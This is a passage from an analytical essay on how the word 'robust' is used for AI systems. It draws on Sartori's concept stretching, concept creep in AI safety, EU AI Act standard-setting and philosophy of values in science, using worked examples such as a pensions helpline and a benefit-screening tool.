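Sartori distinguished a word's extension, the things it applies to, from its intension, the properties something must have for the word to apply. Scholars can soundly widen the extension by dropping some of the properties. In an example he took from the sociologist Neil Smelser, "civil service" is useless for societies without a formal state, "administration" covers more societies, and "staff" covers more still. Each step makes the concept more general, but the remaining properties are still precise.

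Stretching instead widens a concept's extension by blurring the properties that define it. Sartori's example was "group". Some theorists explained politics in terms of groups but never said what was not a group, so nobody could find a case to which the concept didn't apply. Researchers still made useful discoveries because they had ordinary, concrete groups in mind, but the theory was too vague to connect their findings.

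The meaning of "robust" can widen in two ways. An engineer might begin with "accuracy falls by no more than three points in fog". She can allow targets other than accuracy and disturbances other than fog, while still requiring a target, a domain and a tolerance. The word then applies to more things, including fairness gaps and irrigation systems, and any of them can fail the test. If she instead calls a system robust because it is lawful, fair and good for society, she has stretched the word.

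A word stretched to cover every good outcome still excludes the bad ones, so the charge that it excludes nothing is too strong. But readers can no longer tell which good outcome is meant, and a "robust" system could be stable, fair or merely popular. Sartori did think that concepts without boundaries could serve as chapter headings. On that view, the European experts' phrase about a social perspective might be a reasonable heading for a list of requirements, but nobody could test a system against the phrase alone.

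Other political scientists thought Sartori's rules could be too strict. *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited* (1993) points out that he relied on classical categories, which have clear boundaries and properties that all their members share. The members of some useful categories resemble one another as relatives do, without any single feature common to them all. A scholar who insists on a common feature may give up a good category too soon. This helps explain why engineers can reasonably use "robust" both for fixed limits and for average losses. It is less useful to a company that must show a regulator that its product is robust, because a regulator can't check for a family resemblance.

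### How "safety" changed its meaning

People who work on AI have already widened the meaning of a related word, "safe". *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from a common definition in safety science, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. It then applies the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of "concept creep", the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm.

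Haslam described two kinds of creep. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of thing, as when "bullying" came to include the behaviour of adults at work. It creeps vertically when people apply it to milder cases, such as a single act of aggression. According to Fearnley and Habli, "safety" in AI has crept horizontally to cover systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and existential risks, such as humans losing control of a highly advanced AI. It has also crept vertically to cover emotional wellbeing.

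After Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety, the philosopher John Tasioulas objected that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US agency that protects workers from physical harm responsible for preventing discrimination too.

Fearnley and Habli see both benefits and costs in the wider concept of safety, and don't judge whether the change is progress overall. A wider concept encourages developers to consider how different harms interact. It can also lead to clearer safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safety" might mean many things, the writer of a safety case has to specify which harms it covers. The costs include "safetywashing", in which a company presents an improvement in a model's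 general abilities as an improvement in safety, and quarrels between research communities.

Fearnley and Habli rely mainly on definitions and statements by researchers, governments and institutes. This evidence shows that the wider uses exist, but not how common they are or how quickly they spread. They also acknowledge that their starting definition isn't the only one in safety science.

The comparison with "robust" is imperfect, because that definition of safety already required someone to judge which risks were unacceptable, and the wider use mainly added more harms to consider. Most technical definitions of robustness leave such judgements to whoever chooses the target and the tolerance, although structural engineers' definition is an exception because it refers to "disproportionate" damage. Using "robust" to mean "socially acceptable" therefore implies a judgement that many engineers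 wouldn't expect, which makes confusion a greater danger with "robust" than with "safe".

### Choices that look like measurements

A pensions helpline uses software to turn callers' speech into text. When the helpline changes its phone system, accuracy stays the same for callers under 75, who make 90 per cent of the calls, but drops by 20 percentage points for older callers. The overall drop is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 points.

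With a tolerance of three points, the software counts as robust to the new phones. The arithmetic is correct, but somebody chose to judge the software by the average call rather than by the worst-served group of callers. A manager who sees only a tick beside "robust" can't tell that anyone made that choice, or who made it.

This objection is fair to raise against the report the manager received, but weak against the wider use of the word. The target was ordinary accuracy, so a company that used "robust" only in its technical sense could have produced the same tick. A demand for robustness "from a social perspective" might have prompted somebody to ask about the older callers. Leaving out the parts of a robustness claim risks concealment, whether the target is technical or social.

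Dobbe and colleagues make the related argument that mathematics alone can't remove the vagueness in what counts as safe. They describe AI development as a kind of "machine politics", because design choices reorganise the settings in which people live. On their view, a more exact formula wouldn't settle how the helpline should treat its older callers, though it could show more clearly what those callers would lose under each option.

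### Who gave the committees a mandate?

Providers who interpret the EU's AI Act themselves usually face higher costs and less certainty than those who follow a harmonised standard, so the people who write the standards decide much of what the Act requires in practice. They have a great deal to decide about robustness because, as *Lost in Vagueness* points out, Article 15 contains no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds.

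Campaigners object to who writes the standards. *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, describes the standards bodies as private organisations that industry dominates, and opposes leaving them any decision that affects key political and legal points. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports that the bodies dealing with AI are heavily skewed towards the tech industry and work behind closed doors.

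Research institutes have similar concerns. Most of the experts the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted said civil-society groups face prohibitive barriers to taking part. These include the time it takes, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry voices. The Weizenbaum Institute argues that the Act risks relying too heavily on private governance, at the expense of democratic oversight.

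The questions these bodies must answer are also new to them. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the EU had long used harmonised standards and the CE mark for product safety, but never to attest that a product respects fundamental rights. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the draft Act and the draft request to the standards bodies both linked standards to fundamental rights without specifying how the two relate. *Standardised bias?* notes that the Act's rules on biased data leave much of the technical detail to standards.

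The standards bodies have a mandate to write the standards, because the Commission asked them to, but whether they have the authority to decide what is fair is a separate question. The European Parliament has no binding veto over a harmonised standard, and the public usually has to pay to read one. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, which may make them easier to obtain.

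Defenders can reply that if a standard contains no threshold, each provider chooses its own, and providers have even less authority than a committee to settle questions of value. This is a better reply than saying that committees have always made value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable in a children's chemistry set. That precedent shows only that the problem is old. Nearly everyone wants to protect children from burns, but people disagree deeply about which errors an AI system should equalise between groups.

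Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default*, propose taking these decisions away from both. They point out that nobody can apply concepts such as fairness without answering "hard normative questions". Under their proposal, standards would set the minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, and local stakeholders would make the ethical decisions. For example, a standard might require the supplier of the pensions helpline to publish the helpline's accuracy for each age group. The pensions office and its callers would then decide how large a gap between age groups to accept.

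Laux and colleagues want the people who can legitimately make such decisions to have the right information. The proposal doesn't remove every value judgement from the standard, because somebody still has to decide which groups the supplier must report on. A small pensions office may also lack the expertise or bargaining power to refuse a system that its callers consider unfair.

### Values in the technical definitions

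The first argument for the wider use is that the technical use was never free of values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

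A short calculation shows how the cost of an error affects the decision. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that a claim is false. If wrongly accepting the claim costs A and wrongly rejecting it costs R, accepting it has the lower expected cost when pA < (1 − p)R, or

p < R/(A + R).

If wrongly accepting a claim is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, p has to be below 20 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, p has to be below 1 per cent.

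Suppose that a system may make errors in at most 10 per cent of cases, and a tester finds 40 errors in 500 cases, or 8 per cent. The true rate might still be above the limit. If the tester considered every possible rate equally likely before the test, the chance that it is above the limit is about 7 per cent. That risk may be acceptable for software that sorts lost-property reports but not for software that sets insulin doses. Testing more cases would reduce the uncertainty, but someone would still have to decide when to stop.

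Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. The tester could report the 7 per cent and let the buyer decide. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is.

Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, a study of the chemical dioxin, experts disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours tends to overstate the danger, and not counting them tends to understate it. Testers of AI systems face the same choice when they must record a borderline answer as right or wrong. Freiesleben and Grote cite Douglas's work when they warn against using a model whose performance is very sensitive to expected changes,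 especially where money, law or health is at stake.

The argument about the consequences of error therefore applies to robustness claims at several points. People choose the target and the tolerance partly by asking which failures would do the most harm, and they decide how much testing is enough on similar grounds.

### Does a value-laden choice make the result a value judgement?

A robustness claim can rest on a standard that reflects people's values without itself being a value judgement, so it is still possible to confuse the two. In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished between characterising something and appraising it. A vet who says that a dog is anaemic is applying a standard that people developed because they care about health, but she is characterising the dog's blood. Someone who didn't care whether the dog lived could look at the same blood count and agree with her.

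A robustness claim with fixed parts is a characterisation in the same way. Two managers at the pensions helpline may disagree about whether the software is robust *enough*, but both will calculate an overall drop of two points. They may also disagree about the claim that the software "is robust" if it states no target, because each will assume a different one.

Douglas similarly distinguishes two roles for values. They may help a scientist decide how much evidence is enough, but they must not replace evidence. For example, a ministry may demand extra tests of a tool because a mistake would be cruel, but it must not conclude that the tool works because that would be convenient.

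Thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, make technical and normative claims harder to separate. John McDowell doubted that an outsider could reliably apply a word like "cruel" to new cases without understanding the values of the people who use it. R. M. Hare thought that one could separate the description from the approval or disapproval. "Robust" in its four-part sense fits Hare's view fairly easily. Engineers can call a computer virus robust and wish that it weren't, and someone who doesn't care about pedestrians can still run a test in fog correctly. "Robust from a social perspective" is harder to separate in this way, because it may describe nothing once the approval is removed.

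The philosopher Anna Alexandrova has suggested how researchers can study claims that contain a value judgement. In a 2018 paper on the science of well-being, she called an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation "mixed" if at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. An example is "Long commutes reduce well-being", which researchers can test with data only after they have decided what well-being consists of.

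Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science if researchers state their value assumptions openly, check whether those assumptions are controversial, and consult the people concerned. The claim "The software stays fair when the phone system changes" could meet these conditions. The supplier would have to explain what it counts as fair and ask older callers whether they agree, and the rest would be ordinary testing.

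Consultation may not lead to a single right answer. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better than the other, though the choice between them may matter a great deal. A helpline that makes fewer mistakes with older callers but keeps everyone waiting longer might be on a par with one that does the reverse. If so, more data won't show which is better, and the callers have a strong claim to take part in the choice.

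### Can a developer disown what people do?

Another argument for the wider use is that a purely technical reading lets developers disown failures they could have foreseen. For example, a hospital alarm may be as accurate at night as during the day but go off so often that the night nurses mute it. If robustness is judged only by the alarm's accuracy, the supplier can truthfully call it robust and blame the nurses when a patient dies, even though anyone who had spent a night on the ward could have predicted the muting.

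This argument is also a reconstruction, although it draws on Dobbe and colleagues, who treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and procedures. Fearnley and Habli cite similar criticism from researchers who find that developers often assess safety by looking only at technical components, such as data quality.

Critics can answer that responsibility doesn't depend on vocabulary. The hospital's contract could require a trial on a working ward as a test of "usability" or "safety", and a court could find the supplier negligent without mentioning robustness. This is a good answer where such duties exist. But if a law or contract requires only robustness, a narrow reading of the word may leave the nurses' reaction untested.

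### A tool that is steadily unjust

A hypothetical case shows what each side gets right. Suppose a ministry wants to spend less on a disability benefit without changing the law. It knows that some people entitled to the benefit would stop claiming it if they had to complete a 40-page form again. It buys a screening tool that predicts who these people are, then sends the form only to them.

In each of six cities, 10,000 entitled people are due to renew their benefit each year, and 2,000 of them would give up if they received the form. The tool selects 2,000 people. Of these, 1,600 give up and lose their benefit, while 400 complete the form and keep it. The tool also misses 400 people who would have given up, so it is wrong about 800 people, or 8 per cent. The ministry estimates the misses from an earlier trial in which it sent the form to people at random. Over five years, the error rate stays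 between 7 and 9 per cent in every city, below the ministry's limit of 10.

| | Error rate | Entitled people who lose their benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The tool as it is | 8% | 1,600 |
| A tool with no errors | 0% | 2,000 |
| A tool with twice the errors | 16% | 1,200 |

The tool is robust by any technical definition that takes its error rate as the target, but it does more harm the better it works. If its error rate had doubled in one of the cities, 400 more people there would have kept their money each year.

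Critics of the wider use have good grounds for concern. When the ministry announces that the tool is "robust across cities and years", members of parliament may hear an assurance that it treats people properly. The 400 people whom the tool misses count as errors because they keep money they are entitled to, and calling them errors obscures the choice behind that label. The engineers who set the limit at 10 per cent had no authority to approve the tool's purpose, but their test report makes that purpose look respectable. But if "robust" could apply only to good outcomes, the ministry's opponents would have to deny that the tool was robust, even though its steadiness is part of what makes it dangerous.

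Defenders of the wider use can reply that a social target would have exposed the harm. Before the tool, all 10,000 people in each city kept their benefit, and now only 8,400 do. If the target is the share of entitled people who keep their benefit, and the tolerance is two percentage points, the 16-point drop far exceeds it in every city. A parliament could have stopped the tool by writing this requirement into the purchasing rules. But if the rule were carelessly written, the ministry could take the tool's first year as the baseline and report a stable 84 per cent.

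Neither test explains why the purpose is unjust. The tool takes money from people who have a legal right to it, by exploiting their illness, exhaustion or difficulty with forms. The ministry might answer that anyone who really needs the money will complete the form. Researchers could partly check this by comparing the wealth and health of the people who gave up with those of the rest. But five years of steady error rates have no bearing on whether a government may use paperwork to ration a legal right, which is a question of justice.

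### Three remedies

The ministry's announcement would mislead fewer people if the ministry followed any of three rules about the word "robust".

| Remedy | What the ministry would have to announce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the word technical | "The tool's error rate is robust." | Listeners may still hear praise |
| Keep the word broad, but state all four parts and who set them | "In six cities over five years, the tool was wrong about at most 9 per cent of people when predicting who would give up their benefit. The ministry chose this measure and set the limit at 10 per cent." | It is long, and a euphemism can disguise the target |
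| Use separate words | "The tool's error rate is stable. We have not assessed whether the tool is just." | Laws and standards already use "robust" |

Restricting "robust" to technical uses would answer the stretching argument, and it is close to what Tasioulas and Albergotti seem to want for "safety". It would do less to answer the other three arguments, because the choice of target would still depend on values and the helpline's manager would still see an unexplained tick. It is also hard to say which targets are technical. An engineer can measure the gap in accuracy between older and younger callers as easily as the average accuracy, so banning "robust" from claims about the gap would rule out a testable claim along with the vague ones.

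Stating all the parts of a robustness claim has more support among people who write about these terms. *Lost in Vagueness* calls an instruction such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" too vague, and Fearnley and Habli ask researchers and policymakers to say explicitly what they mean by safety. Saying who set those parts goes beyond Freiesleben and Grote's definition, but Alexandrova's advice to consult people supports it, because people can't challenge a decision without knowing who made it.

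Following this rule would embarrass the ministry, which is an advantage, because an honest statement of the target reveals what the tool is for. A dishonest ministry could write "predicted response to routine review" instead, so someone outside the ministry would have to check the description as well as the numbers.

Using separate words for technical and normative claims makes it easier to see when one is missing. A ministry that had to report on stability and justice under separate headings would have to defend the tool's purpose under justice or leave that section visibly blank. Fearnley and Habli see a similar advantage in keeping even an imperfect distinction between AI safety and neighbouring fields such as ethics, because it can help people decide who is responsible for what. The drawback is that some claims are both technical and normative. For example, "the gap between age groups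 is small and stays small" concerns fairness and stability. If an office assigned these to different teams, the claim might go untested.

The choice also depends on who is writing. The EU's AI Act already uses the word "robustness", so the people who write standards for it can't drop the word, but they can require providers to state every part of a robustness claim. Journalists and ministers can instead call a tool "stable" or "fair", depending on which they mean.
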